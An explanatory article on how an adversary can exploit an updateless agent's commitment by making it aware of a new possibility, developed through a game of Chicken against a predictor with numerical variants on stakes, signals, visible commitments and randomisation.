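# How an adversary can exploit a commitment by making the committed party aware of a new possibility

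## Commitment, prediction and possibilities not yet thought of

In game theory, a commitment is a policy that an agent has bound itself to follow, even if a different act looks better later. Bargainers make commitments because an opponent who knows that the other side will not give way has a reason to give way itself. But a bargainer can weigh only the possibilities it has thought of when it commits, and its opponent may know of others. The opponent can truthfully mention one of these, which may lead the bargainer to conclude that it should have chosen a softer policy. If that policy suits the opponent, the bargainer has given way because it learned something true. The bargainer may have reasoned correctly at every step, since a policy can be the best one over all the opponents it might have met and still lose to this particular opponent.

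*Open-minded updatelessness*, a July 2023 post by Macé, Clifton and Kollin on the online forum LessWrong, describes this problem. The problem combines older ideas, the oldest of which is that people can benefit in a negotiation by limiting their own options.

### Chicken and the missing steering wheel

The usual illustration is the game of Chicken. Two drivers head towards each other on a narrow road, and each can swerve or go straight (game theorists also say "dare"). Each driver would most like to go straight while the other swerves. Having both swerve is second best, swerving alone is worse, and a crash is the worst outcome for both. Each driver's best move is therefore the opposite of the other's. Leaving aside random strategies, the game has two equilibria, meaning outcomes in which neither driver would gain by changing only their own move. In each, one driver goes straight and the other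 swerves, but the rules don't determine which driver does which.

Now suppose one driver pulls out her steering wheel and throws it out the window where the other driver can see. She can no longer swerve, so he must either swerve or crash. He swerves, and she gets her best outcome only because giving up an option changed his choice. A person deciding alone never gains by giving up an option, since she could leave it unused.

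The economist Thomas Schelling, whom Fontaine (2024) counts among the most influential analysts of commitment, worked out when such moves succeed. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) describes a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and wants to persuade the seller that he will pay no more than $16,000. The seller has no reason to take his word for it, so the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him. Once the seller sees the contract, he can accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

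The bet works only if the buyer cannot undo it and the seller knows about it. *The Strategy of Conflict* also notes that the seller can look for the third party and offer him a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet, and then the bargaining starts again. An adversary may thus defeat a commitment by getting it revised. Awareness growth, the subject of the later work, gives an adversary another way to do this, by changing what the committed party itself wants to be committed to.

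Later work has kept both conditions. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (2023) models a commitment as a cut in the game tree, the diagram of all possible sequences of moves. Before play starts, the agent deletes some of its own later moves, and the other players see which ones. Choosing a cut becomes the first move of a larger game, and whoever has that first move has the advantage. In practice agents rarely delete a move outright. According to *The Benefits of Coarse Preferences* (2022), they typically take an action before play that would leave them far worse off if they broke the commitment.

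### The race to commit first

If both sides can commit, it matters who commits first. Schelling imagines a culture in which everybody treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. If each party knows the worst price the other would accept, the first to make a firm offer wins, because the other party's only alternative is no deal. He then supposes that the parties bargain by letter, and that each vow takes effect when it is signed, not when it arrives. Two letters can now cross in the post, binding the parties to incompatible prices and preventing a sale that both wanted.

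Under these conditions a party gains from being known to be unreachable. Messages cannot deter someone who cannot receive them, so the other side has to be the careful one. Schelling adds that not knowing about the other party's commitment ceremonies may help for the same reason, as long as the other party is fully aware that they are not known. Ignorance can therefore be a bargaining asset, which suggests why an opponent might want to remove it.

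Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, gave this struggle for the first move its current name and argued that it might matter for advanced AI. The argument concerns "consequentialists", in the narrow sense of agents who choose entirely by expected consequences and do not care how the present situation came about. Such an agent will threaten someone if it expects the victim to yield without retaliating. It will also yield to a credible threat, because the threat's unfairness is a fact about the past. The agent that commits first therefore largely controls the choice of the agent that commits later, so each wants to be first.

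An agent also has a reason to wait, since it can learn more and make a better commitment. Kokotajlo claims that agents will not strike a sensible balance between this motive and the motive to commit early. The agents would be better off as a group if they all thought longer, but each one gains by committing while it still knows little. He expects agents to commit much sooner than would otherwise be best, before they are as wise as they will become.

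In this argument, which agent moves first depends on how much each had learnt about the other when it chose, not on when it acted. Suppose that A decides on Tuesday, but B worked out on Monday what A would decide and adapted to it. A has then moved first, although B acted a day earlier.

The danger is that two parties will commit without knowing of each other's commitments, as when both drivers in a game of chicken throw out their steering wheels at the same moment. Kokotajlo gives an example with two AI systems that each resolve early on to punish anyone who bullies them. One counts any demand beyond the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other any demand beyond the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Both solutions are mathematical rules for dividing something reasonably, but they can give different splits. Years later the systems meet, each makes a demand it thinks reasonable, and they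 end up in a war that neither intended. Kokotajlo labelled his claims as weakly held and said he was not certain the problem was a big one. He thought that in ordinary life concern for reputation usually outweighs the pressure to give in. But in his example each system committed without having considered a standard of fairness that the other might hold, and the 2023 problem concerns this kind of omission.

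### Policies, predictors and the view from the starting point

A policy specifies what an agent does in each situation it might meet. For example, if a driver in Chicken sees the other car's move before making her own, her policy must specify one move for when the other car swerves and one for when it drives straight. She has two possible moves in each situation, so she has four policies to choose from.

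A predictor is a player who foresees the other player's policy and chooses the best response to it. Macé and colleagues assume a perfect predictor, who moves before the driver but knows what she would do in either situation. Because of this, she cannot bluff, but she also needs no physical device to commit herself. A settled disposition to go straight has the same effect on him as a missing steering wheel.

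Her result now depends on how she makes decisions. Suppose first that she chooses afresh after each observation. She sees the other car coming straight at her, compares swerving with crashing, and swerves. That is sensible at the moment of choice, but the predictor foresaw it, and it is the reason why he went straight. Suppose instead that she compares whole policies before anything has happened. A policy of going straight whatever she sees will lead the predictor to swerve, so it gives her the best outcome. The policy includes an instruction to crash if he comes straight on, but against this predictor she never has to carry it out, because he avoids the situation in which it applies. (Against a driver who never swerves, she would have to.)

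An agent of the second kind is updateless. It chooses the policy that is best over all the situations that might arise, weighted by its prior, the probabilities it assigned before observing anything. Such a policy is usually called ex ante optimal. The policy can prescribe different acts for different observations, but the agent does not reconsider the policy itself after an observation.

The best-known theory of this kind is updateless decision theory. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* credits Wei Dai with inventing it, while Arbital's *Updateless decision theories* credits Dai and Vladimir Nesov. Macé and colleagues distinguish the theory from updatelessness, which they treat as a way of planning that several theories could share. The exploitation problem concerns this way of planning.

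In most decisions the two methods recommend the same acts. Someone who decides in the morning to take an umbrella if it rains will still want to take it when it rains. As Arbital explains, the methods can differ when an agent's payoff depends on what it would have done on seeing something that it never in fact sees. Prediction and threats both produce such cases. In standard game theory it is irrational to carry out a threat that would harm the agent who made it, as Alignment Forum's *Updateless Decision Theory* points out, because by then the threat has failed and only the harm remains. An agent deciding from the starting point also counts all the occasions on which a credible threat would have worked.

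People disagree about whether these two ways of choosing are rivals. On one view, they answer different questions, about which policy is best and which act is best, and both answers can be right. *Coherent Care* attributes this view to the philosopher Daniel Herrmann, finds a similar one in Will MacAskill's work, and argues against it. Whoever is right, the exploitation problem arises for any agent that in fact keeps to its policies, whether from conviction or because it cannot back out.

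Updatelessness also makes the commitment race more consequential. Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making a great many commitments at once, since the agent settles how it will respond in every bargain it might face. An agent known to be updateless has an advantage over one that reconsiders, so agents in a commitment race are under pressure to become updateless early.

### Not thinking of a possibility, and thinking it unlikely

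Choosing from the starting point requires a list of the situations that might arise, and a real agent's list will have gaps. An agent is unaware of a possibility when it has never conceived of it, which differs from having considered it and found it improbable. Macé and colleagues give the example of a board game player who does not know that a crucial rule exists. She has never considered whether there is such a rule, so she has not assigned it even a low probability. If she discovers the rule during the game, she undergoes awareness growth, meaning that she comes to conceive of a possibility she was unaware of before.

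The difference matters because the ordinary method of learning from evidence works only on possibilities that are already on the list. The method is conditioning, and Bayes' rule gives the formula:

P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / P(E)

In Bayes' rule, H is a hypothesis, E is the evidence, and P(H) is the prior probability of H. In Schelling's house example, suppose the buyer gives a 1% prior to the hypothesis that the seller has bound himself not to go below $19,000. A seller who has done so will certainly turn down $16,000, while one who has not will turn it down, say, one time in twenty. If the buyer offers $16,000 and the seller refuses, the buyer's probability that the seller is bound rises from 1% to about 17%. A second refusal with the same probabilities would raise it to about 80%, making a hypothesis the buyer had thought very unlikely the leading explanation.

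A buyer who has never imagined that a seller could bind himself cannot make this calculation, because he has no P(H) to put into the formula. Entering zero does not help, since a prior of zero stays at zero after any number of refusals. Conditioning rules out some of the possibilities he already has in mind and rescales the probabilities of the rest, but it never adds a new possibility. If his prior ruled out the evidence itself, P(E) is also zero and the formula gives no answer.

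After awareness growth, the agent needs a new prior that spreads its probabilities over a longer list of possibilities. The old prior does not determine how much probability the new one should get. Macé and colleagues stress that revising a prior in this way is different from conditioning. They use the term "awareness state" for the set of propositions an agent is currently aware of, and each awareness state needs its own prior.

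Becoming aware of a new possibility creates a difficulty for an updateless agent that ordinary evidence does not. The agent follows the policy that was best from its starting point. As long as the list of possibilities stays fixed, that policy is the same before and after any observation (ties aside), so an opponent cannot change it by showing the agent evidence. Once the list grows, the starting point could be either the prior the agent actually had or the prior it now thinks it should have had. These may favour different policies, so an opponent who can choose whether the list grows may be able to choose which policy it will face.

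### Why the problem came up in 2023

Macé, Clifton and Kollin took up this question because they wanted to prevent artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems with abilities about as broad as a person's, from making catastrophic strategic commitments. They saw missing hypotheses as one possible cause of such commitments. For instance, an AGI might fail to conceive of certain attitudes to fairness among the parties it bargains with, and so settle on demands that those parties will fight rather than accept.

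Macé and colleagues argue that early systems might bind themselves while their awareness is still limited, because, as Kokotajlo argued, waiting is a disadvantage in a commitment race. This is their answer to the objection that a very capable system would soon think of everything relevant and commit itself only then. Early systems might also hastily adopt a form of updatelessness that handles awareness growth badly. Macé and colleagues therefore asked what a committed system should do when it becomes aware of a possibility that would have changed the commitment it wanted to make.

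They worked through the question using a game of Chicken against a predictor, in which the driver has not thought of an opponent who never swerves. They conceded that such an opponent may be quite unlikely in Chicken, but used him to represent cases they found more plausible, such as an opponent who has already committed for reasons of fairness that the agent has not thought of.

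## Chicken against a predictor: the exploitation step by step

Macé and colleagues call the driver Alice. The predictor moves first, either swerving or daring, and Alice sees his move before making hers. She gets 0 if she dares and he swerves, −1 if she swerves and he dares, and −10 if they crash. If both swerve, her payoff must be between −1 and 0 for the game to be Chicken, but the exact figure doesn't affect the argument. The predictor ranks the outcomes the same way from his own side.

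Two letters describe each of Alice's policies. The first is her move if the predictor swerves, and the second is her move if he dares. Under "ds", for example, she dares if he swerves and swerves if he dares. The predictor foresees her policy, and only the second letter affects his move. He swerves if she would answer a dare with a dare (dd or sd), because daring would cause a crash, and he dares if she would answer by swerving (ds or ss), because he can do so safely.

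Alice ranks her policies by expected utility:

U(σ) = the sum, over all outcomes o, of P(σ leads to o) × u(o)

Here σ is a policy and u(o) is Alice's payoff in outcome o. Decision theorists disagree about how to define the probability that a policy leads to an outcome, and Macé and colleagues leave the choice open. The choice doesn't matter in this game, because Alice is certain how the predictor responds to each policy. If the predictor is the only kind of opponent she can face, dd gives her 0, the most she can get, while any policy of swerving after a dare gives her −1.

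### If Alice knows about the crazy type from the start

Suppose the opponent can now be one of two types. The normal type foresees Alice's policy and responds to it as before, while the crazy type dares whatever her policy is. "Crazy" describes only his behavior, so the label can apply to a predictor who dares by mistake, one who wrongly predicted that Alice would swerve, or one who is perfectly rational but has unusual preferences.

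Chance picks the opponent's type before the game, and Alice does not learn which type she has drawn. Suppose she is aware of both types and gives the crazy type a prior probability of p. If she stands firm (dd), the normal type swerves and she gets 0, but the crazy type dares and they crash:

U(dd) = (1 − p) × 0 + p × (−10) = −10p

If she yields to a dare (ds), both types dare, she swerves, and she gets −1 in either case:

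U(ds) = −1

Yielding is therefore better when −1 > −10p, that is, when p > 1/10. Neither of the other two policies does better. Under ss both types dare, as under ds, so she again gets −1. Under sd she would swerve even when the normal type swerved, and she would still crash into the crazy type.

The normal type benefits from the crazy type's existence here, even though nobody has learned anything new. When p is above 1/10, Alice yields to every dare because some dares come from drivers who will not stop, and she can't tell the two types apart. The normal type foresees this and dares too.

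### If she has not thought of him

Suppose instead that Alice has never conceived of an opponent who dares no matter what. As far as she knows, every predictor is normal, so she adopts the policy of standing firm and is certain that the predictor will swerve. If he dares anyway, his move contradicts her understanding of the game. Macé and colleagues assume that she then becomes aware of the crazy type.

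This way of modelling awareness comes from Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2012). In a standard game, all the players are aware of the whole game tree. *Dynamic Unawareness and Rationalizable Behavior* instead uses several trees. One contains everything that can happen, and the others contain only what some player conceives of at some point in the game. Alice's game needs two trees, a full one with both types of predictor and a smaller one with only the normal type. Alice is at first aware of only the smaller tree, and a dare makes her aware of the full one. The predictor is aware of the full tree throughout.

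Alice may act differently if she is unaware of the crazy type than if we keep a single tree and have her give that type a probability of zero. Heifetz and colleagues show how this can happen with an example. A decision maker has to choose between two options, and an expert who has seen the true state of the world recommends one of them. Both lose 1 if the choice does not fit the state, and the expert loses a further 10 if he lies. Suppose he recommends the option that fits a state to which she had given zero probability. If she looks for a sensible explanation of his advice, she will conclude that the state has occurred, since he had no reason to lie, and she will follow the recommendation. A decision maker who has never conceived of that state can't draw this conclusion, so she decides that the expert has behaved irrationally and ignores him.

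The distinction between being unaware of the crazy type and giving him zero probability matters in Chicken too, though for a different reason. If an updateless Alice had considered the crazy type and given him zero probability, she would keep that prior whatever she saw. Standing firm would still be worth 0 by that prior, so she would dare even if her opponent dared, and the normal type would have to swerve. The normal type can profit only if Alice adopts a new prior, which she does because the old one left out the crazy type.

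The assumption that a dare makes Alice think only of the crazy type is a simplification. Macé and colleagues note that she might instead suspect that the predictor really swerved and her senses deceived her. Similarly, Heifetz and colleagues note that surprising advice might lead their decision maker to imagine a state in which the expert's interests are opposed to hers, and she would then reject a sound recommendation.

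### Three histories and a third letter

In an ordinary game, Alice's history would consist of what she has seen and done. Here it also includes what she is aware of, which gives her three possible histories:

- h1: she has seen the predictor swerve, and she is aware only of the normal type.
- h2: she has seen the predictor dare, and she is aware only of the normal type.
- h3: she has seen the predictor dare, and she is aware of both types.

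Only h1 and h3 can occur in actual play. A dare always makes her aware of the crazy type, so she never reaches h2. In her original picture of the game, h2 is the position she would be in if the predictor dared.

A full policy now needs three letters, one for each history. By her original reasoning, the first two are both "d", because an Alice who knows only of the normal type does best to dare in h1 and h2. That leaves "ddd", under which she also dares in h3 even though she has thought of the crazy type, and "dds", under which she swerves in h3.

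Alice could not have written the third letter at the start, because she could not have described the situation it refers to. Heifetz and colleagues say that in games of this kind a player does not necessarily "own" her full strategy when play begins. The strategy is a description, from outside the game, of what she would do in each position if she reached it. The predictor can foresee all of it, so he knows how Alice will react to an idea she has not yet had.

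### Why the normal predictor dares

Suppose Alice is open-minded, meaning that she revises her prior and her policy when her awareness grows. In h3 she asks what probability she should have given the crazy type before the game began, had she thought of him. This probability, again called p, is a new prior that doesn't count the dare as evidence. She then follows the policy that would have been best from the start under that prior. As for an Alice who was aware of both types all along, ddd is worth −10p and dds is worth −1, so she will choose dds if p is above 1/10.

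The normal predictor works this out before he moves. If he foresees ddd, he knows that daring would end in a crash, so he swerves. Alice then dares and gets 0, without ever thinking of the crazy type. If he foresees dds, he dares, because Alice then thinks of the crazy type and swerves, which is the outcome he likes best. If he swerved instead, Alice would be in h1, where she dares.

He doesn't have to tell her anything, because the same move puts pressure on her and makes her aware of the possibility that leads her to give in.

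Revising the policy from ddd to dds has opposite effects against the two types. Against the normal type it costs her 1, because she gets −1 where standing firm would have given her 0. Against the crazy type it saves her 9, because she gets −1 instead of −10. Weighting each effect by the probability of meeting that type gives the overall change:

−1 × (1 − p) + 9 × p = 10p − 1

The table works this out for two values of p.

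| | Against the normal type | Against the crazy type | Overall | If p = 0.5 | If p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand firm (ddd) | 0 | −10 | −10p | −5 | −0.5 |
| Yield once aware (dds) | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Effect of revising | −1 | +9 | 10p − 1 | +4 | −0.5 |

If p is 0.5, Alice expects 50 normal and 50 crazy opponents in every hundred games. If she stood firm, she would lose 500 points in crashes. If she yields, she loses 100 points, half of them to normal predictors who would have swerved if she had stood firm. Yielding leaves her 400 points better off, even though every normal predictor exploits her.

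If p is 0.05, she expects only five crazy opponents in a hundred. She would lose 50 points by standing firm and 100 by yielding, so she keeps her original policy. The normal predictor foresees this too and swerves.

The revision can benefit her even when most dares come from normal predictors. Under dds both types dare every time, so a dare is no evidence about which type she is facing. If p = 0.2, four in five dares come from normal predictors taking advantage of her, but yielding still gives her an expected gain of 1.

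The exploitation works even if Alice considers why the predictor made her aware of the crazy type. Heifetz and colleagues argue that a player whose opponent makes her aware of something should ask what he was trying to achieve, rather than dismiss it as an unintended consequence. Alice can conclude that she is probably facing a normal predictor who dared in order to make her swerve. Her choice stays the same, because the value of −1 for dds already assumes that the normal type will dare. No one has deceived her either, since the crazy type is a real possibility. If she had known of this type from the beginning and given it the same prior, the normal predictor would still have dared and she would still have swerved.

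But her gain depends on how accurate her new prior is. Suppose she settles on p = 0.5, but only one opponent in a thousand is actually crazy. She would have lost an average of 0.01 per game by standing firm, and she loses 1 by yielding. The revision is still ex ante optimal by her own prior, but nearly all of its actual effect is to let normal predictors win.

### What counts as exploitation

Macé and colleagues give a definition in two parts. It concerns an agent's criterion for choosing policies. The agent is exploitable by awareness growth if there is some decision problem with adversaries in which, for some priors and some type of adversary, both of these hold:

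1. The best policy for that type of adversary increases the agent's awareness.
2. Against that type, the policies that the agent finds optimal after its awareness has grown give strictly lower expected utility than those that were optimal before. The agent chooses the new policies from those still available to it, and it evaluates both old and new in its new awareness state.

A policy is still available if it agrees with what the agent has done so far. Alice has not yet moved when she reaches h3, so both ddd and dds are available to her.

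When p is above 1/10, she meets the definition. The normal type's best policy is to dare, which makes her aware of the crazy type. Her new policy gives her a payoff of −1 against the normal type, whereas her old one gives her 0.

The figure of 0 is what ddd would have earned Alice against the normal type from the start, because he would have foreseen it and swerved. She uses this figure even though she calculates it in h3, where daring would now mean a crash.

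The definition doesn't count how revising affects Alice's payoff against anyone else. A dare from the crazy type also makes her aware of something new, but he does not exploit her, because revising raises her payoff against him by 9. An open-minded Alice who settles on p = 0.05 still counts as exploitable, because the definition requires only that the loss occur for some priors. She loses nothing to the normal type in this game, but the same way of choosing would have led her to yield if she had settled on p = 0.5.

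In a footnote, Macé and colleagues also describe informally how the problem can arise. An adversary can make the agent aware of a fact that changes the agent's mind about the best policy in a way that benefits the adversary. The change harms the agent in the worlds where the adversary brings about the discovery, but it is optimal at the outset, over all possible worlds. In Chicken, the harm is the 1 that Alice loses to the normal type, and the change is optimal at the outset if 10p − 1 is positive.

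Better reasoning would not protect Alice. When p is above 1/10, dds is the best policy by her new prior, but the normal predictor exploits it. He can't exploit ddd, but that policy is worse by the same prior. So no way of revising commitments can guarantee both that an agent's policy is ex ante optimal and that nobody can exploit the agent through awareness growth. Macé and colleagues conclude that if Alice endorses her new prior and insists on a policy that is optimal by it, she has to accept that some opponents may exploit her. She could protect herself by refusing to revise, but then she would crash into every crazy driver she met.

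### An Alice who chooses afresh

We can compare the open-minded Alice with a driver who chooses afresh after each observation. As before, this driver swerves whenever her opponent dares, so the normal predictor always dares. She would swerve at any value of p, even if she were certain that her opponent was normal.

He doesn't need to make her aware of anything, since she would give way even if she never thought of the crazy type. On a natural reading of the definition, she is not exploitable by awareness growth, because she does no worse after it than before. She does badly against the normal type whether or not she becomes aware of the crazy type.

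An updateless Alice can do better than this driver only if she is willing to crash. At p = 0.05 she keeps to ddd, gets 0 against the normal type and −10 against the crazy type, and averages −0.5, while the driver who chooses afresh always gets −1. If the updateless Alice sees a dare, she knows that her opponent is crazy, because a normal predictor would have foreseen ddd and swerved. She also knows that daring will cause a crash, but her policy is still to dare. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT*, an essay on why anyone would follow updateless decision theory, acknowledges more generally that acting updatelessly means doing something that is, to a first approximation, bad by one's current lights.

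When p is above 1/10, the open-minded Alice and the driver who chooses afresh both swerve after a dare, and each gets −1 against either type. Alice has lost the advantage that her commitment gave her over the normal predictor. But she swerves because of the prior she has just adopted, and with a low enough prior she would have dared. The normal predictor therefore has to know, before he dares, how much probability she will give to a possibility she has only just thought of, because if he overestimates it and she dares too, they crash.

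## Changing one assumption at a time: when the exploitation works

Macé and colleagues worked through Alice's game for one set of payoffs and one kind of predictor. Changing their assumptions one at a time shows which ones the normal type depends on. The calculations for these variants are illustrations based on their game and do not come from their post.

### The stakes

Let k be what Alice loses by yielding and c what she loses in a crash, with c larger than k. In the original game k is 1 and c is 10. Standing firm (ddd) is worth −cp, because she crashes into every crazy driver, and yielding once aware (dds) is worth −k. She therefore revises her policy when −k > −cp, which gives a general threshold:

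p > k/c

If she would lose only 2 in a crash, she yields when she thinks more than half of her possible opponents are crazy. If she would lose 1,000, she yields when she thinks more than one in a thousand are. The normal type wins the same amount from her in both cases, but when the crash is worse for her, a much more remote possibility is enough to make her yield.

We can also write the threshold as odds, p/(1 − p) > k/(c − k). Here k is what Alice gains by standing firm instead of yielding if her opponent backs down, and c − k is what she loses if he doesn't. In the original game the ratio of k to c − k is 1 to 9. *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, an essay on extortion, similarly lists a low ratio of what the target could gain by refusing to what it could lose among three conditions under which extortion works well.

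Carrying out a threat usually hurts the threatener too, so threats are hard to believe. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, concluded that the threatener's problem is to make his threat plausible enough, for example by binding himself or by appearing irrational. In Alice's game, k/c is how plausible a crash has to be. The normal type needs Alice to believe that enough irrational drivers exist and to be unable to tell that he isn't one, but he doesn't have to persuade her that he is probably irrational.

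### If Alice had known all along

Suppose Alice knows about both types from the start and gives the crazy type the same probability that the open-minded Alice settles on later. She then gets the same payoff against each type as the open-minded Alice does, at every value of p.

So an unaware Alice who yields is no worse off than a well-informed one. What she has lost is an advantage over the normal type that she owed to her ignorance, and the same ignorance would have cost her 10 against every crazy driver. (Someone who thinks that the well-informed Alice is already the victim of a threat will not find this reassuring.)

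Awareness growth does give the opponent some control over whether Alice considers the crazy type. A well-informed Alice has that type in mind whatever her opponent does, but an unaware Alice stands firm until something makes her think of it, and in this game a normal predictor can do that by daring. Both lose 1 to the normal type, but by Macé and colleagues' definition only the unaware Alice is exploitable by awareness growth, because the well-informed Alice has nothing left to become aware of.

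Learning late can also leave Alice with fewer options. Suppose that before setting out she could have taken another road, for a payoff of −0.5. If she had known about the crazy type and given him a probability above 0.05, she would have taken it, because standing firm on the narrow road is then worth less than −0.5 and yielding is worth −1. If she first thinks of him when she sees a dare, she is already on the narrow road. If her new prior is above 1/10, she yields and gets −1, which is 0.5 less than she would have got on the other road.

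### A sign that marks the crazy type

Now suppose that every crazy driver has a bumper sticker that no normal predictor can get hold of. Alice can yield to dares from cars with the sticker and stand firm against all others. She gets −1 against the crazy type. The normal type foresees that an unmarked dare would end in a crash, so he swerves and she gets 0. Overall she gets:

−1 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = −p

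This is better than yielding to everyone (−1) and better than standing firm against everyone (−10p) at any p between 0 and 1. Alice still changes her policy when she becomes aware of the crazy type, and her payoff is 9 higher whenever she meets him, but the normal type gains nothing from the change.

The result depends on how hard the sticker is to forge. If a fraction f of normal predictors can forge it and Alice yields to marked cars, she loses 1 against the crazy type and 1 against each forger, for an expected payoff of −(p + (1 − p)f). That beats standing firm as long as f is below 9p/(1 − p), which is about 47% at p = 0.05. If a fifth of normal predictors can forge the sticker, Alice gets −0.24 by yielding to marked cars and −0.5 by standing firm, so she yields and the forgers exploit her. A fairly reliable sticker can therefore help Alice on average while letting some normal predictors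 exploit her at a value of p where, without the sticker, she would have stood firm and nobody could have exploited her.

Commenters discussed this kind of forgery under a LessWrong post by Samin (2024), *How to Give in to Threats (without incentivizing them)*. One pointed out that any driver will swerve for a boulder that rolls into the road, which gives opponents a reason to make themselves look like boulders. Another added that an opponent can send a subordinate who has no authority to negotiate, as companies do with some customer service staff. Samin answered that an agent should swerve for natural boulders but not for boulders that are there because somebody expected it to swerve.

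That rule would protect Alice if she could tell where a boulder came from, but then she would have a reliable sign. If she can't tell, she has to weigh the probabilities as before. An opponent who meets her repeatedly may also be able to imitate the crazy type convincingly. Models of reputational bargaining examine this possibility.

### An opponent who does not predict

Suppose the normal type is cautious and swerves whatever Alice's policy is. Then she gets 0 against him under both ddd and dds, so revising doesn't change her payoff against the normal type. It still raises her payoff against the crazy type by 9. Her expected payoff therefore rises by 9p, which is positive however small p is. If her opponent dares, she now also knows that he is crazy.

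An opponent who can only guess how Alice will respond takes a considerable risk in trying to exploit her. Suppose his payoffs mirror Alice's, so he gets 0 if he dares and she swerves, −1 if he swerves and she dares, and −10 in a crash. If he thinks she will yield to a dare with probability r, his expected payoff is −10(1 − r) from daring and −1 from swerving, so he dares only if r is above 0.9. He must be more than 90% sure that Alice will think of the crazy type when she sees the dare, give that type enough weight, and change her policy.

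The game also assumes that predicting Alice's policy doesn't reduce the predictor's payoff. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) studies games in which one player can give up a fixed amount of payoff to simulate the other before moving. The paper is motivated by AI agents, whose behavior someone might predict by reading their source code or running a copy. In Alice's game, even a small loss of payoff from predicting can undermine a policy of standing firm. If the normal type expects her to stand firm, he can avoid that loss by swerving without checking her policy. But her policy affects him only if he checks it, so an Alice who knows about the crazy type would then do better to yield to dares. The normal type can work this out as well, so he may dare without checking.

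### A commitment he can see, and one he cannot

Alice could try to prevent the revision by installing a device that locks her steering if the other car dares, so that she cannot yield, whatever she later thinks of. If the normal type sees the device, he swerves, and she gets the same −10p overall as under ddd.

If he can't see the device, the result may be much worse. A perfect predictor would foresee the device too, so suppose instead that he knows how Alice reasons but not what she has done to her car. When p is above 1/10, he expects her to yield once she is aware of the crazy type, so he dares. She cannot swerve, and they crash. She now gets −10 against both types.

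Like the house buyer's bet, the device has to be irrevocable and visible to the other side. Conitzer (2016) points out in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* that announcing a move is not enough. In his example, the player who only states what she will do always has a reason to do something else afterwards, so the other player ignores the statement.

A device that everyone can see stops the exploitation, but it can leave Alice worse off than being exploited would. At p = 0.2, the visible device gives her −2, while yielding to every dare gives her −1. If Alice had thought of the crazy type and given him this probability, she would leave her steering unlocked. If she hasn't thought of him, she is certain that every opponent will swerve, so she sees no harm in locking it.

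Macé and colleagues suggest one reason an open-minded agent might still want to stop revising its policy. Other agents may find a fixed policy easier to simulate, which would make it a more effective commitment. An opponent facing a fixed policy doesn't have to work out how Alice would respond to a new idea.

The opponent can also become a crazy type by locking his own steering before he considers Alice's policy. A commenter on Samin's post raised this objection to the idea that firm policies prevent threats, arguing that the threatener and the target have the same incentive not to let their strategy depend on the other's. The commenter allowed that something might favor the targets, such as cooperation among them, but thought that other factors might favor the threateners. Alice's game leaves out this possibility by assuming that the normal type always adapts to her.

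### Leaving the answer to chance

So far Alice has had to either yield to every dare or stand firm against every dare. She could also randomize. Suppose that she dares whenever her opponent swerves, but when he dares, she dares with probability q and swerves otherwise. The normal type's payoffs again mirror hers, and he foresees q but not the result of the draw.

If he swerves, he gets −1. If he dares, he gets −10 with probability q and 0 otherwise, or −10q on average. He therefore swerves if q is above 1/10, and Alice needs only slightly more than a 10% chance of a crash to deter him. Since he swerves, she gets 0 against him. The crazy type still dares, and against him her average payoff is about:

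0.1 × (−10) + 0.9 × (−1) = −1.9

Overall she gets about −1.9p, which is always better than the −10p she gets from standing firm. When p is below about 0.53, it is also better than the −1 she gets from yielding. With only the two fixed answers, she did better to yield at any p above 0.1. Now, between 0.1 and about 0.53, she does better to randomise, which deters the normal type. Above about 0.53 she still does better to yield, and he can still exploit her.

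The protection disappears if he foresees the draw itself. He then dares exactly when the draw tells her to swerve. Against him she gets −1 with probability 1 − q and 0 otherwise, and against the crazy type she gets −10 with probability q and −1 otherwise. Adding these up, weighted by the probability of each type, gives:

−(1 − p)(1 − q) − p(1 + 9q) = −1 + q(1 − 10p)

If p is above 1/10, any increase in q makes her worse off, so her best choice is q = 0 (always yielding). If p is below 1/10, her best choice is q = 1 (always standing firm). The threshold is again the original one, and randomising never beats the better of the two fixed policies.

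| Probability of the crazy type | Always yield | Always stand firm | Dare 10% of the time, draw hidden | Dare 10% of the time, draw foreseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.10 | −0.95 |
| 0.2 | −1 | −2 | −0.38 | −1.1 |
| 0.5 | −1 | −5 | −0.95 | −1.4 |
| 0.6 | −1 | −6 | −1.14 | −1.5 |

Kovařík and colleagues illustrate the difference with rock-paper-scissors. If a robot picks each move with probability one third, knowing only these odds doesn't help an opponent, but an opponent who can predict the robot's random number generator wins every time. Similarly, Conitzer points out that committing to odds can be worth more than committing to any single move, but randomising gains nothing if the other player sees the result of the draw before acting. In his example, the best single move to commit to is worth 2, while committing to odds of about one half is worth almost 2.5.

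Chance helps Alice because a guaranteed crash is a far bigger threat than she needs. *Randomization of Threats and Promises*, a paper from the RAND research institute, describes randomisation as a way of making indivisible things divisible. Alice can't threaten part of a crash, so she reduces the threat by making a crash only, say, 10% likely.

The 10% figure depends on the normal type's payoffs, not Alice's. If he lost only 2 in a crash, she would have to dare more than half the time to deter him. She would then get about −5.5 against the crazy type, and randomising would beat yielding only if p were below about 0.18. So she has to know roughly how much he would lose in a crash. Samin advises targets who know nothing about the threatener's payoffs never to give in. For Alice that means ddd, which gives her −10p and is worse than yielding when p is above 1/10.

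### Refusing unfair offers some of the time

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and decision theory, has proposed a similar defence for bargaining. It began with the suggestion, in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (Yudkowsky, 2013), that an agent accept an unfair deal only if the other side also does worse than it would in a fair one. Suppose a fair deal would give each side 12 and no deal would give each side 8. An agent following this principle refuses a deal that gives it 9 and the other side 14, because accepting would reward the other side for proposing an unfair deal. It may accept a deal that gives it 10 and the other side 11, because the other side would have got 12 from a fair deal.

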